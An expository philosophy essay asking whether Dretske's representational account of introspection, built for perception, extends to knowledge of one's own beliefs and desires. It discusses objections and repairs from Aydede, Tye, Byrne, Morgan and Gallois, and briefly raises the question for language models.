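# Whether Representational Accounts of Introspection Extend from Perception to Beliefs and Desires

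## Introspection, beliefs and desires

According to representational accounts of introspection, people learn what they are experiencing or thinking by attending to the things their minds represent, such as a ball or a street, without having to look inward at the experience or thought itself. The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) developed the best-known account. He developed it for perception, and philosophers disagree about whether it extends to beliefs and desires.

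Suppose a woman on her way home sees a red ball in the road, believes that the corner shop is shut, and wants a beer. She knows all three of these things about herself without watching her own behaviour or asking anyone. Her knowledge of what she sees looks fairly easy to explain, because if someone asks, she can look at the ball and answer. The shop is out of sight, and she may have learned its hours years ago. She can still answer a question about her belief by thinking about the shop, but she then relies on a remembered fact rather than on anything in view. Her knowledge that she wants a beer is even harder to explain, because everything true of the beer in her fridge, such as that it is cold and that two bottles are left, would be just as true if she didn't want one.

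### What the terms mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers of mind place on introspection. The process must produce judgments about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was going on a moment ago. Learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror doesn't qualify, since the same method works on other people. Many philosophers add further conditions, such as that introspection be direct, or that it detect a state that existed before the introspection began. An account on which people know their minds by thinking about the world may fail both, and some philosophers would therefore not call it introspection. Dretske did, and William Lycan, one of his main opponents, described the account Dretske sought as "counter-etymological", because the word comes from the Latin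 for looking into.

A belief has a content and an attitude. The content is what the state is about, such as that the shop is shut. The attitude is the kind of state it is, in this case believing rather than wanting or fearing. A self-ascription is a judgment or statement that one is in a certain mental state, and it is correct only if it gets both the content and the attitude right. A man who mistakes his fear that the shop is shut for a belief that it is shut gets the content right but the attitude wrong. A belief about the shop is a first-order belief, and the belief that one has that belief is a second-order one. A creature can have a mental state without having a second-order belief about it. Dretske observes in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* that infants and animals are conscious without knowing that they are.

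People seem to know their own minds better than they know other people's, and also to know them in a different way. Alex Byrne distinguishes these two points in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). Someone has privileged access if her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. She has peculiar access if she can know her own mental states in a way that she cannot use to know anyone else's. Neither entails the other. Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves much as they know their neighbours, but with more evidence, because they are always present to observe their own behaviour. That would give them modestly privileged access without peculiar access. Someone with an inward faculty that usually misfired would have peculiar access that wasn't privileged. Byrne still expects the two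 to be connected, since the special way of knowing presumably explains the greater reliability, and he thinks a good theory should show how.

Privileged access falls well short of infallibility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is mistaken, and so is she. (That entry uses "privileged access" for the security and the special method together, as many writers do, so the phrase needs watching.)

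In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief may be at the front of her mind while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, but for most of the day she holds it without thinking about it. It is then a stored belief, which many philosophers call a standing or dispositional belief. Almost everything a person believes is stored at any given time, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on belief, only a few beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. Desires can be stored too, as when someone wants for ten years to see Lisbon but feels the want only now and then. A judgment, by contrast, is an event in which someone settles a question at a particular moment. The question "Do you believe the shop is shut?" normally concerns the stored belief, but thinking about the shop in order to answer produces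 a judgment, which might not match that belief.

### Why looking inward seems unpromising

A representational theory of mind holds that mental states are representations, meaning that something in the head stands for a way the world might be. According to Jun (2015), in *Dretske on Introspection and Knowledge*, Dretske claims that all mental facts are representational facts and that all representational facts are facts about informational functions. A state's informational function is roughly the job it has acquired of carrying information.

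The theory relies on a distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content, which Dretske explains in *Experience as Representation* using books. The vehicle of a story is the printed book, and the content is what happens in the story. A book can contain a story about dragons without containing any dragons. Someone who can't read Chinese could examine every page of a Chinese novel without learning what the story is about. Dretske thinks brains are similar. An observer who looked inside the head of a person seeing an orange pumpkin would find grey, soggy tissue and nothing orange, because the experience represents the pumpkin as orange but is not itself orange.

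The printed marks get their meaning from the people who use the language, but nobody gave brain states their meaning. Dretske holds that they get it from their relations, including past ones, to things outside the head. He accepts that two biologically identical organisms with different histories could therefore represent their surroundings differently. The view that content depends partly on the environment is called externalism. If externalism is true, a person who inspects one of her own thoughts, however closely, seems to be in the position of the reader with the Chinese novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes the resulting tension. Knowing what one thinks would seem to require knowing about one's environment, which takes investigation, yet people seem to know what they think without investigating.

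Paul Boghossian argued in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) that people must know their thoughts by inner observation, by inference, or on the basis of nothing. He ruled out inner observation because the content of a thought is relational, and observing an object does not reveal its relational properties. He also argued that neither inference nor knowledge based on nothing would give anyone truly privileged access to their thoughts. Since people plainly do know many of their thoughts, at least one step in the argument must be wrong.

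The step about observation is open to doubt. Being a dime is a relational matter, yet people recognise dimes by looking at them, as course notes from Notre Dame point out. Boghossian replies that this is possible because a coin's look correlates with what it is, and that thoughts have no such correlation. One objection, in lecture notes from MIT (2005), is that he relies too heavily on features of outer perception. The same notes offer speech as a further test, since a listener seems to hear what a speaker is saying, though the meaning of the words is not a feature of the sound alone. Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge, deny that recognising a state requires identifying the relations that make it what it is. Boghossian's argument therefore makes looking inward unpromising and puts a burden on anyone who believes in it, but does not refute it.

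### Inner sense and the outward look

The idea of an inner sense goes back at least to John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that the mind's awareness of its own operations is enough like the senses to be called "internal Sense". In the twentieth century, David Armstrong described introspection as a self-scanning process in the brain. A mechanism takes a mental state as input and produces an awareness of that state as output, and the two are distinct states connected only causally. The mechanism has no organ like the eye, and most of its defenders agree that introspecting has no sensory feel of its own, unlike seeing red. One attraction of this view is that such a mechanism could in principle scan experiences, beliefs and desires alike. It also offers a simple explanation of peculiar access, since the scanner is connected to only one brain. Some versions also provide a reply to Boghossian, because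 the mechanism copies the content of the scanned state into the new belief and so doesn't need to work out what that content is. Dretske objected that he had experiences of beer bottles but no experiences of beer-bottle experiences, and he thought "inner sense" labelled the knowledge without explaining it. Lycan, who defends inner sense, concedes that the scanner does not represent an experience as having properties of its own.

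On the outward-looking account, a person answers a question about her own mind by answering a question about the world, without using an inner scanner. This is called the transparency method. G. E. Moore remarked in 1903 that when we try to examine the sensation of blue, we see nothing but the blue. Byrne draws the lesson that a person finds out whether she sees a blue mug by attending to the mug. Gareth Evans applied the idea to belief in 1982. Asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if he were asked whether there will be one. Dretske took a similar view of experience. In a 1994 passage that Byrne and Paul (2015) reproduce in *Dretske on introspection*, he held that the objects a person perceives in order to learn about her mind are "seldom internal and never mental". Byrne sees an advantage in the method because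 it uses only abilities people need anyway for knowing about mugs and wars, whereas inner sense requires an extra faculty. The difficulty is that political turmoil in Eastern Europe, which is evidence about whether there will be a war, does not look like evidence about what anybody believes. According to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Evans did very little to resolve this puzzle.

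These views can be combined. The outward-looking view usually includes two claims, that people learn about their minds by considering the world and that they don't learn about them by looking inward. One can accept the first claim, reject the second, and hold that people learn about their minds in both ways.

### Why beliefs and desires are the hard test

Dretske once suggested that his account would cover thought as well as sensation. He wrote in 1994 that for anyone who regards both as ways the brain represents external affairs, introspection is almost as unproblematic as reading one's weight off a bathroom scale. Byrne and Paul point out that he then discusses only knowledge of perception. He does include perceptual judgments, such as the judgment that a thing one sees is an artichoke, but they find it unclear how the theory is supposed to work even for those. Aydede's *Is Introspection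 Inferential?* (2002) also treats the account as one about experiences, and mentions William Seager's attempt to extend it. Aydede finds the extension so natural that he thinks doubts about whether it works for beliefs and desires would also cast doubt on the account of perception.

The obvious obstacle is that beliefs and desires have no sensory objects. Seeing the ball puts the ball in view, but believing that the shop is shut puts nothing in view, and many beliefs concern things nobody could look at, such as prime numbers or next year's harvest. The problem is worse for desires, because people very often want something that has not happened, as when the woman wants to drink a beer tonight.

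Another problem is that different attitudes can have the same content. A farmer may want rain tomorrow, a bride may fear it, and a forecaster may believe it is coming. All three have the same rain in mind, so none of them can tell which attitude they have just by attending to the rain. Dretske acknowledged this difficulty in the case of thought, noting that when someone thinks about the beer in the fridge, the beer does not indicate that they are thinking about it.

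It isn't obvious that looking inward would reveal beliefs and desires any better than looking outward does. On standard views, a desire for lemonade consists partly in dispositions to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. The belief that there is lemonade in the refrigerator consists partly in dispositions to go there when one wants lemonade and to be surprised on finding none. On these views, whether an attitude is a belief or a desire depends on how it would combine with the person's other states, in circumstances that may never arise. If externalism is true, the attitude's content also depends on relations to the world. Neither a passing feeling nor the lemonade itself displays all of these relations.

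Most of these states are also not conscious when someone asks about them. The ball is still in the road while the woman considers what she sees, but she may have formed her belief about the shop so long ago that she has forgotten how.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that different mental states may require different methods of introspection. The woman might know what she sees by looking, what she believes by considering what is true, and what she wants by considering what is desirable or by interpreting her own feelings and behaviour. Byrne argues that the outward-looking method can and must extend to mental states in general, but several critics doubt that it works for desire. According to the Blog of the APA, it is unclear whether Evans meant it for anything besides belief.

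The question also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they produce fluent sentences about what they believe and want. They learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so these sentences could be mere imitation. Deciding whether they are anything more requires an account of what it takes to know one's own beliefs and desires.

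## Dretske's account of how we know what we perceive

Dretske set out his account in his 1994 paper "Introspection" and in the second chapter of his 1995 book *Naturalizing the Mind*. He based it on a comparison with measuring instruments. A speedometer's job is to carry information about a car's speed. Dretske calls this kind of job an indicator function, and on his theory a state with an indicator function is a representation. A pointer resting at 37 means 37 miles per hour, even if the speedometer is faulty and the car is doing 50.

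A speedometer gets its function from its designers. According to Dretske, the senses got theirs from evolution, and beliefs get theirs from learning. Jun explains the difference with Dretske's example of two cars that have the same speedometer mechanism, which responds to how fast the axle turns. One car has larger tires, so it travels farther with each turn. Its owner writes "60" at the spot on the dial where the other owner writes "50". In both cars, the pointer's position has the built-in function of indicating a certain rate of rotation, but the owners have given it the added function of indicating different speeds. Dretske compares sensory experience to the built-in function and belief to the one the owners added. The way red things look to a person depends on the visual system she inherited, whereas what she believes about them depends on concepts she has learned and could revise.

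### Learning one fact by perceiving another

Dretske distinguishes seeing an object from seeing that something is true. A person can see an artichoke without knowing what it is. She can also see from the label on a closed box that there is an artichoke inside, without seeing the artichoke. On Dretske's account, sensory experience represents objects, while beliefs and judgments, which require concepts, represent facts about them. A cat can smell burning toast, but it can't smell that toast is burning, because it has no concept of toast. Byrne and Paul doubt that the distinction between objects and facts matches the one between experience and belief so neatly. When a straight stick looks bent, the experience itself already seems close to representing that the stick is bent. This objection probably doesn't undermine Dretske's account of introspection, which mainly depends on the claim that someone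 can learn a fact about one thing while perceiving another.

In what Dretske calls displaced perception, someone learns that k is F by perceiving that h is G, where h is a different thing from k. A man steps on a bathroom scale, sees the pointer at 170, and learns that he weighs 170 pounds. A driver sees the needle of the fuel gauge at "E" and learns that the tank is empty, although she can't see the tank. The driver also needs what Dretske calls a connecting belief, here the assumption that the tank is empty if the needle points to "E". She may never put it into words, but a passenger who lacked it would see the same needle and learn nothing about the fuel.

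Dretske claims that introspection works in this way too. When a woman looks at a red ball and learns that she is having an experience of red, she perceives the ball but learns a fact about her experience. The thing perceived can also be in her own body, as in Byrne and Paul's example of someone who learns that she is in pain by perceiving an event in her foot. To learn the fact about her experience, the woman must represent the experience as a representation. Jun compares this to thinking of a photograph as a picture of someone rather than as a piece of paper weighing two grams. The woman therefore needs the concept of an experience as well as the concept of red. On this view, as Aydede puts it, people without the concepts would be blind to their experiences but not to the world.

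### The pressure gauge

It isn't obvious why looking at a ball should reveal anything about an experience. Dretske explains this by returning to instruments. A thermometer represents the temperature of whatever it is in, such as coffee, a living room or somebody's mouth, but it does not represent which of these it is in. Byrne and Paul doubt that this is true of all instruments, since a household thermostat can display that it is 66 degrees downstairs. From the thermometer, Dretske concludes that knowing an instrument's "mind" would mean knowing what value it represents, without necessarily knowing what object has that value, or even whether any object does.

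Suppose the numbers have worn off a pressure gauge attached to a tank at 14 pounds per square inch (psi), and an observer wants to know what pressure the gauge represents the tank as having. She has to know that the gauge's function is to indicate pressure, and what pressure would put the pointer in its current position if the gauge were working properly. She can't learn this just by looking at the pointer. Measuring the tank by other means would give 14 psi, which is the wrong answer if the gauge is faulty. She could instead calibrate the gauge by making sure it was in working order, waiting until the pointer reached the same position, and measuring the pressure independently. If the result was 10 psi, then that position means 10 psi, and the gauge was misrepresenting the pressure in the 14 psi tank as 10 psi.

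The gauge can't calibrate itself, because it can't check whether it is working or measure the tank independently. Dretske argues that it doesn't need to, and that it "need only look at the world" to find out what its state means. Unlike the observer, the gauge is in the state being interpreted. The tank has put it into a state that represents the pressure as 10 psi, which is what the pressure would be if the gauge were working properly. So in registering the tank as being at 10, the gauge already has the figure that the observer had to work out, and that figure is the same whether the real pressure is 10 or 14. (Dretske changes the numbers partway through and has the gauge represent 14 psi, which makes the passage hard to follow.) He thinks people have authority about their own experiences because they occupy those states rather than observing them from outside.

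A gauge has no concepts, so it knows nothing about pressure or about itself. Dretske claims only that the information is already there for a creature that can use it. But his phrase about looking at the world can mislead. The tank is at 14 psi, but the gauge represents it as being at 10, so checking the tank itself would give the wrong answer about what the gauge represents. A creature in the gauge's position would still have to get from representing the tank as being at 10 to judging that it represents the tank this way. In Dretske's account, the connecting belief allows it to take this step.

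### Misperception and the missing inference

In ordinary displaced perception, the perception must be accurate and the connecting belief must be true, so a man can't learn his weight from a broken scale. Cheng, in *Privileged Access to Information*, reports that Dretske exempts introspection from both requirements. Someone who misperceives a red flower as yellow can still learn that she is having an experience of yellow, for the same reason that a faulty gauge's state can still mean 10 psi when the actual pressure is different.

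Byrne and Paul ask what the argument for this exemption is, since many philosophers concluded from a 1963 article by Edmund Gettier that knowledge can't rest on a false assumption. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to get it right, but she doesn't know the time, and a natural explanation is that she relied on the false assumption that the clock was running. The woman looking at the flower also seems to rely on a false belief, that the flower is yellow. In *Knowing What I See*, Byrne (2012) suggests a better explanation, that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Relying on the stopped clock could easily have led to a false belief about the time, but misperceiving the flower's colour would not easily lead the woman to a false belief about how it looks to her. This reply seems to save Dretske's exemption for false perceptions, though it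 gives less support to the exemption for false connecting beliefs, since a bad enough assumption would produce errors all the time. Jun argues that there is a deeper conflict with Dretske's own general theory of knowledge, which requires a person to have a reason that she would not have if her belief were false.

Cheng's main complaint is that introspection doesn't feel like an inference. People don't normally reason that a flower looks red, so their experience must be of a certain kind. This is weak evidence that no inference takes place, because an inference can be too quick to notice. But Dretske still needs a reason, other than how introspection feels, to think that one does.

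In a 1999 paper, "The Mind's Awareness of Itself", Dretske explained the same knowledge without mentioning connecting beliefs. He distinguished awareness of an object, of a property, and of a fact. On his account, a woman looking at a red flower is aware of the flower and its colour. This makes her aware that she is having an experience of red, but not aware of the experience as an object. Cheng objects that a young child may see the same flower and colour without becoming aware of any fact about an experience. The natural explanation is that the adult, unlike the child, understands how flowers and experiences are related, but this explanation relies on a connecting belief again.

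### Aydede's search for a connecting belief

If there is a connecting belief, we should be able to say what it is. One candidate is that the ball would not look red to the woman unless she were having an experience of red. That is true, but to use it she must already know that the ball looks red to her, which is a fact about her experience, and the inference has to begin with something she can learn about the ball. Aydede takes the inference to begin with the belief that the ball is red and end with the belief that she is seeing it as red, and he considers what could connect the two.

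His first candidate, which he labels CB1, is that if the ball is red, then I am now seeing it as red. This is false, because there are red balls that nobody is looking at. A man who relied on it would conclude that he was seeing a red ball whenever he remembered that there was one in the attic. Dretske's defenders might answer that people hold the belief unconsciously, or that a connecting belief doesn't have to be true. Aydede replies that if introspection depended on a premise that is routinely false, its conclusions would be true only by luck, and people would not have the knowledge that Dretske set out to explain. Specifying in CB1 that the belief about the ball came from vision would make the account circular, because the woman would have to know that it came from vision before she could conclude that she was seeing the ball as red.

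The second candidate, CB2, is that if I have just come to believe that the ball is red, then I am seeing it as red. To use this premise, the woman must first know that she has the belief, which is already introspective knowledge. If she inferred that she has it, that inference would need its own connecting belief, presumably that if the ball is red, then I believe it is red. That is false for the same reason as CB1, since a ball can be red without her having any opinion about it. If she knew about her belief without inference, it would be unclear why she needed an inference to know about her experience, though Aydede grants that treating the two differently would be consistent. In any case, CB2 is false, since she could have come to believe that the ball is red because somebody told her.

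Aydede considers a third version, CB2*, suggested by remarks Dretske made in conversation, but doubts that Dretske accepted it. CB2* covers only beliefs formed without inference. If I have just come to believe, without inferring it, that the ball is red, then I am seeing it as red. The idea is that people learn by watching others that colours go with sight and sounds with hearing, and then apply this theory to themselves. Similarly, someone who has learned from a biology book that all humans have kidneys can conclude that she has kidneys without ever seeing them.

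CB2* is closer to being true, but Aydede thinks it assumes too much, because the woman must be able to tell by introspection which of her beliefs she formed without inference. If she can keep track of that, she could presumably also keep track of whether a belief came from her eyes or her hands, and she wouldn't need the theory.

There are also properties that people can detect with more than one sense, which philosophers call common sensibles. If someone comes to believe without inference that a thing is spherical, she can't use CB2* to tell whether she saw or felt the shape, although she normally knows. Dretske told Aydede that he didn't think there were any common sensibles. Aydede considers having to deny them a serious drawback, and it is hard to disagree, since a person can apparently check by touch whether a coin is as round as it looks.

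Bodily sensations cause more trouble for the account. Suppose that pain represents injury. A man with a pain in his liver would have to believe that his liver was injured, notice that he believed this, and then use his theory to conclude that he was in pain. Aydede thinks this alone is almost enough to refute the account, because people often know that they are in pain without having any belief about an injury. A defender might reply that the word "pain" refers to the injury. Aydede answers that a man with a damaged leg would then still be in pain after painkillers had removed all feeling from it, which isn't how people use the word. He found that many representationalists dispute this point. With itches, the order seems to be the reverse of what the theory requires. When a spot on someone's back starts to itch, she knows about the itch first and may then guess that something is disturbing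 her skin. She may not know what the experience represents, beyond some kind of disturbance. In a later paper, *Is the experience of pain transparent?* (2017), Aydede accepts a weak claim of transparency for both bodily sensations and ordinary perception, and distinguishes it from the stronger thesis that representationalism implies.

His last objection to CB2* is that it gives the woman no special authority about her own experience. Suppose a friend somehow knows that she has just come to believe, without inference, that the ball is red. The friend could apply the same theory and would be in as good a position as the woman to say what she is experiencing. This is especially damaging because Dretske had used the gauge to explain how being in a state gives an advantage in knowing about it, and anyone who has the premises can make an inference through CB2*.

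Aydede concludes that there is no suitable connecting belief after eliminating the three candidates he could think of, so a better candidate would undermine his argument. All three also describe what the woman learns from the ball in very little detail, as just the fact that it is red.

### Tye's reliable process

Another way out is to keep the displaced perception model but deny that it is inferential, as Michael Tye, another leading representationalist, does with his version. According to Aydede, who discusses the proposal in a note, Tye holds that introspection is a reliable process that takes the content of an experience as input and delivers the knowledge that an experience with that content is occurring. The process needs no connecting belief, so the falsity of CB1 and CB2 doesn't matter. Aydede answers that Tye has merely stipulated that the process isn't an inference. Someone who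 asks how introspection works wants to know how the process gets from the content to the knowledge, and calling it reliable doesn't explain that. Aydede therefore still counts Tye as an inferentialist as long as Tye keeps the displaced perception model.

In a later essay, *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, Tye compares introspection to hearing an oven timer. A cook with his back to the oven hears the timer ding and becomes aware that the muffins are cooked, without being aware of the muffins. The example shows that a person can be aware of a fact about something without perceiving the thing. It doesn't show that this can happen without inference, because the cook needs to assume something about how the timer is related to the muffins. A visitor who thought the sound came from a telephone would learn nothing about the muffins.

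Aydede's demand may still be too strict. Many explanations in psychology stop at a mechanism that reliably turns one state into another, and seeing presumably involves many such steps that nobody performs as an inference. Tye faces a more serious difficulty, because a process that takes an experience as input and produces a belief about it sounds much like the inner sense that Dretske rejected and Lycan defends. Tye can point out that his process doesn't make people aware of the experience as an object, but most defenders of inner sense also don't think that introspecting has its own sensory feel.

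### Byrne's repair

Dretske later turned against the idea that people can tell what they see just by attending to the world. In the paper on zombies, he imagined human look-alikes that are not conscious of anything. Everything a person sees when she looks around would still be there if she were a zombie, so nothing she sees seems to indicate that she sees it. Byrne restates the problem with a hawk on a fence post. Hawks often sit on fence posts with nobody watching, so the presence of one is very poor evidence that anyone sees it. Aydede's cases had already brought out a second problem. A person can learn that there is a hawk on the post by being told, and the fact that it is there doesn't indicate how she learned of it.

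She could add evidence about her own body, such as that her eyes are open and pointing at the post. That is roughly how she would work out whether another person sees the hawk. Byrne doesn't think she relies on such evidence in her own case, and asks the reader to imagine that a strange illness has made her eyelids transparent. She turns to the hawk and shuts her eyes, knowing they are shut. If someone asked whether she saw a hawk, she could easily answer that she did.

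Byrne's solution uses epistemic rules, which have the form "if such-and-such is the case, believe that p". A person follows a rule when she recognises that the condition holds and forms the belief for that reason. One example is the rule "if p, believe that you know that p". Anyone who follows it forms a true belief, because nobody can recognise that there is a hawk on the post without knowing that there is. Byrne calls such a rule self-verifying. The rule still looks terrible as a way of weighing evidence, since the hawk's being on the post is hardly evidence that anybody knows it is there. Byrne concludes that reasoning from poor evidence may still produce knowledge if it is bound to lead to the truth.

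To get a similar rule for vision, Byrne replaces the bare fact about the hawk with the detailed information that seeing it provides about its exact colours and texture, its shape and distance, how it hides part of the post, and how the light falls on it. He calls facts of this sort v-facts. They concern only the hawk and its surroundings, not eyes or experiences, but creatures like us can get them only through vision. His rule is that if a v-fact holds of some object, and the object is a hawk, believe that you see a hawk. Anyone who knows the v-fact must have got it by seeing, so in all ordinary situations following the rule leads to a true belief. Someone who had only heard that there was a hawk on the post couldn't follow the rule, because she would lack this detailed information.

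Byrne's rule is the better connecting principle that Aydede couldn't find, although someone can follow it without believing it as a premise. It also handles the spherical object, since vision presents a sphere with colour and shading, and touch presents it differently. But Byrne's target is slightly different from Dretske's. He explains how someone knows that she sees a hawk, which is true only if a hawk is there, whereas Dretske wanted to explain how she knows what her experience is like even when that experience is wrong.

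Byrne also argues for his rule over a separate mechanism that gives people direct knowledge of what they see. Such a mechanism could break down while vision and reasoning still worked perfectly. The victim would see the hawk well enough to describe its feathers but have to work out from the position of her eyes that she saw it. Byrne thinks this never happens. The nearest case in the medical literature is a stroke patient with vision in a 30-degree wedge who denied that he could see. But he read words with only 51 per cent accuracy, couldn't tell light from dark, and had mild language and memory problems, so it is far from clear that his sight was intact and he lacked only knowledge of it.

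Known illusions are the hardest cases for the rule. A grey patch on a green background can look slightly reddish. Someone who knows about this effect does not seem to believe that the patch is reddish, so she can't start from that belief, but she still knows that she sees the patch. Byrne responds that vision always involves belief, so at some level she does believe that the patch is reddish, but her better-informed belief that it is grey suppresses this one. He argues that some animals probably can't help believing what they see, and that human visual systems are much like theirs. That is possible, but it means that everyone who looks at a familiar illusion has contradictory beliefs, and many philosophers would rather give up the rule.

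Morgan (2025), in *Non-Inferential Knowledge of Perception*, objects to the claim that v-facts come only through vision. Suppose two friends are by a river, and one looks at the water and remarks how blue it is. The other isn't looking but believes her. If her remark expressed part of what she saw, he now knows a v-fact without seeing the river, and the rule would lead him to believe falsely that he sees it. Byrne can avoid this only if words cannot convey v-facts, but Morgan argues that nobody could then say what they see, which even toddlers appear to do. Byrne might answer that a remark conveys only part of the scene and that the rule requires all of it. But Morgan doubts that anyone has beliefs as detailed as a whole visual scene, and without such beliefs nobody could follow the rule. Byrne's view that vision involves belief would help him here, since the beliefs could then be as detailed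 as vision itself, but it would also make his account depend even more on a disputed claim.

Morgan prefers to keep the rule and drop the requirement that people believe the v-fact. On his account, a person has a visual experience of the hawk, attends to what the experience presents, and therefore believes that she sees the hawk. She can't follow the rule this way without seeing the hawk, and illusions cause no difficulty because she doesn't have to believe what they present. This is close to Tye's reliable process, but it specifies the steps. However, she now starts from the experience itself rather than from anything she has learned about the hawk, so it is less clear that she learns about her mind from the world.

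### The account of thought that Dretske promised

None of these repairs carries over easily to belief. Byrne's rule works because people normally learn v-facts only by sight. Someone could read on a sign that the corner shop is shut, hear it from a neighbour or guess it, and the fact has no special richness that marks it as something she believes. Morgan's version has to start from an experience, and a stored belief doesn't supply one.

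Jun notes that Dretske had analysed beliefs and desires as representations in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). But the 1994 paper never delivers the explanation of how people know their thoughts, a gap that Byrne and Paul noticed. Even for perception, they leave it as an exercise for their students to say what the connecting beliefs are and how anyone knows them. Dretske returned to thought in later papers, but the gauge example offers little guidance there, because a gauge does nothing except register the tank it is attached to.

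## Knowing what one believes by considering what is true

Gareth Evans's question about a third world war suggests how someone could learn about their own belief by looking outward, even when nothing is in view. On his account, the woman can find out whether she believes the corner shop is shut by using whatever procedure she has for finding out whether it is shut.

Evans wrote that someone asked whether she believes something "must" answer by considering whether it is true. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review essay on Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this, since she might truthfully reply that she has never thought about the matter. Barnett's *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* also warns against reading much into how people answer such questions. When a stranger asks "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?", you think about the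 route only because he wants directions. If he were just curious about your knowledge of the city, you could say yes without thinking about the route. Similarly, a friend who asks whether you think there will be a war probably wants to discuss the war, not your psychology. Evans's suggestion survives in a weaker form, that people can learn what they believe by considering what is true.

### From displaced perception to a rule

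Robert Gordon developed Evans's idea into what he calls an ascent routine. The speaker reuses whatever process would lead her to make a statement about the world, and puts "I believe that" in front of the result. A child asked "Do you think it's raining?" can look out of the window and, if she is ready to say that it's raining, say "I think it's raining". She can do this reliably with very little understanding of what beliefs are. That makes the routine easy to learn, but also raises doubt about whether she knows anything about her mind, since she might be adding the words by rote.

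William Seager started instead from Dretske's displaced perception model. According to Aydede, he endorses a version of it and tries to extend it to beliefs and other attitudes, in work from around the time of *Introspection and the Elementary Acts of Mind* (Seager 2000). Any such extension seems to need a connecting belief, but the obvious candidate, that if the shop is shut then I believe it is shut, is false, like Aydede's CB1.

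Byrne avoids the false premise by using a rule, which he calls BEL: if p, believe that you believe that p. The letter "p" stands for any statement, such as "the shop is shut". The woman follows BEL when she recognises that the shop is shut and for that reason comes to believe that she believes it. Following a rule, like following a recipe, doesn't require believing a premise, so she doesn't have to think that she believes every truth about shops.

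| | Dretske on experience | Byrne on seeing | Byrne on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts from | The ball is red | Detailed visual facts about a thing, and the fact that it is a hawk | The shop is shut |
| What takes her to the self-ascription | A connecting belief about balls and experiences | His rule for seeing | BEL |
| What she concludes | I am having an experience of red | I see a hawk | I believe that the shop is shut |
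| What happens if she starts from something false | Her conclusion can still be true | Her conclusion may be false, since there may be no hawk | Her conclusion is still true |

Unlike the rule for seeing, BEL leads to a true conclusion no matter how she came to her view about the shop.

### The doxastic schema

Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, treats the move from world to mind as an inference. André Gallois had already set out the corresponding argument and called it the doxastic schema, from the Greek word for belief:

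> p
>
> Therefore, I believe that p.

As an argument, this schema is very bad. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premise is, and the schema is invalid because there are truths that nobody believes. For instance, the number of stars is either even or odd, but no sensible person has an opinion about which. An invalid argument can still be inductively strong, meaning that its premise makes its conclusion likely, but the schema usually isn't. Peterson (2018), reviewing Byrne's book, gives the example of the tallest living person, who is 8 feet 3 inches tall. That fact doesn't make it likely that you believe it. Barnett allows an exception for a weather expert who almost always knows whether it will rain. In her case, the fact that rain is coming would be good evidence that she believes it is.

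Gallois defended the schema by arguing that people who didn't reason this way would end up with an irrational picture of the world. He imagined a man who believes one day that life began in 4004 BC and accepts evolution the next. The man can learn about his own beliefs only as he learns about other people's, and he hasn't behaved in any way that would reveal either belief. According to Gallois, he can't remember having believed yesterday that life began in 4004 BC. He can only remember that yesterday life *had begun* in 4004 BC, which contradicts what he now thinks.

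Byrne answers that the man wouldn't remember anything of the kind. When people change their minds, the new belief replaces the old one, and an animal with no concept of belief can do this without contradicting itself. The man would change his mind without noticing. Byrne seems right, since a memory that kept producing discarded beliefs would be useless. Even if Gallois's argument succeeded, it would show only that using the schema is rational, and someone might use it rationally without gaining knowledge.

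### Why the conclusion comes out true

Byrne's own defence begins with a simple observation about inference. Nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise. If the woman infers from the shop's being shut that she believes it is shut, then she does believe it, and her conclusion is true. (Inference takes a moment, so she could in principle lose the belief before reaching the conclusion, but Byrne thinks the step is too short for this to matter.)

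Byrne takes a harder case from Gallois, in which a man believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller said so. He has no good reason to believe it, and he won't meet her, but he still knows that he believes it. If he infers that he should book a table for two, his conclusion is as unfounded as his premise. But if he infers from the same premise that he believes he will meet a stranger, his conclusion must be true, because he can't reason from the premise without believing it.

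The corresponding schema for knowledge, "p, therefore I know that p", yields a true conclusion only if the person knows that p, so the fortune-teller's client would wrongly conclude that he knows he will meet a stranger. The schema for belief yields a true conclusion even when the premise is false, so Byrne calls it strongly self-verifying. This difference seems to fit ordinary experience, since people are quite often wrong about what they know but much less often wrong about what they believe.

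A remaining objection is that inference from a false premise can't produce knowledge. Byrne answers, as he does for the misperceived flower, that beliefs formed through BEL are typically safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. But he accepts that safety isn't enough for knowledge. A man who accepts a theorem of arithmetic because a coin came up heads has a belief that couldn't have been false, but he doesn't know the theorem.

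Byrne therefore argues that people already form most of their beliefs about their beliefs by following BEL, and that we should assume it produces knowledge unless someone gives a compelling reason to think otherwise. He doesn't claim to have proved that it does. If it does, he can explain both kinds of special access. People have privileged access to their beliefs because the schema is strongly self-verifying. They have peculiar access because the method works only for oneself. Someone who inferred that her friend André believed the shop was shut, just because it was shut, would often be mistaken.

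This defence depends on the claim that people follow BEL, for which Peterson thinks Byrne offers little support. *Eyes Directed Outward* raises a stronger objection. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't. Whichever is true, BEL seems to require each of us to believe that we believe it, but nobody feels any need to do so, and the reviewers conclude that nobody follows the rule. If Byrne restricted BEL to matters that a person has already settled, that person would need to know that she had settled them, which is the kind of knowledge that BEL should explain.

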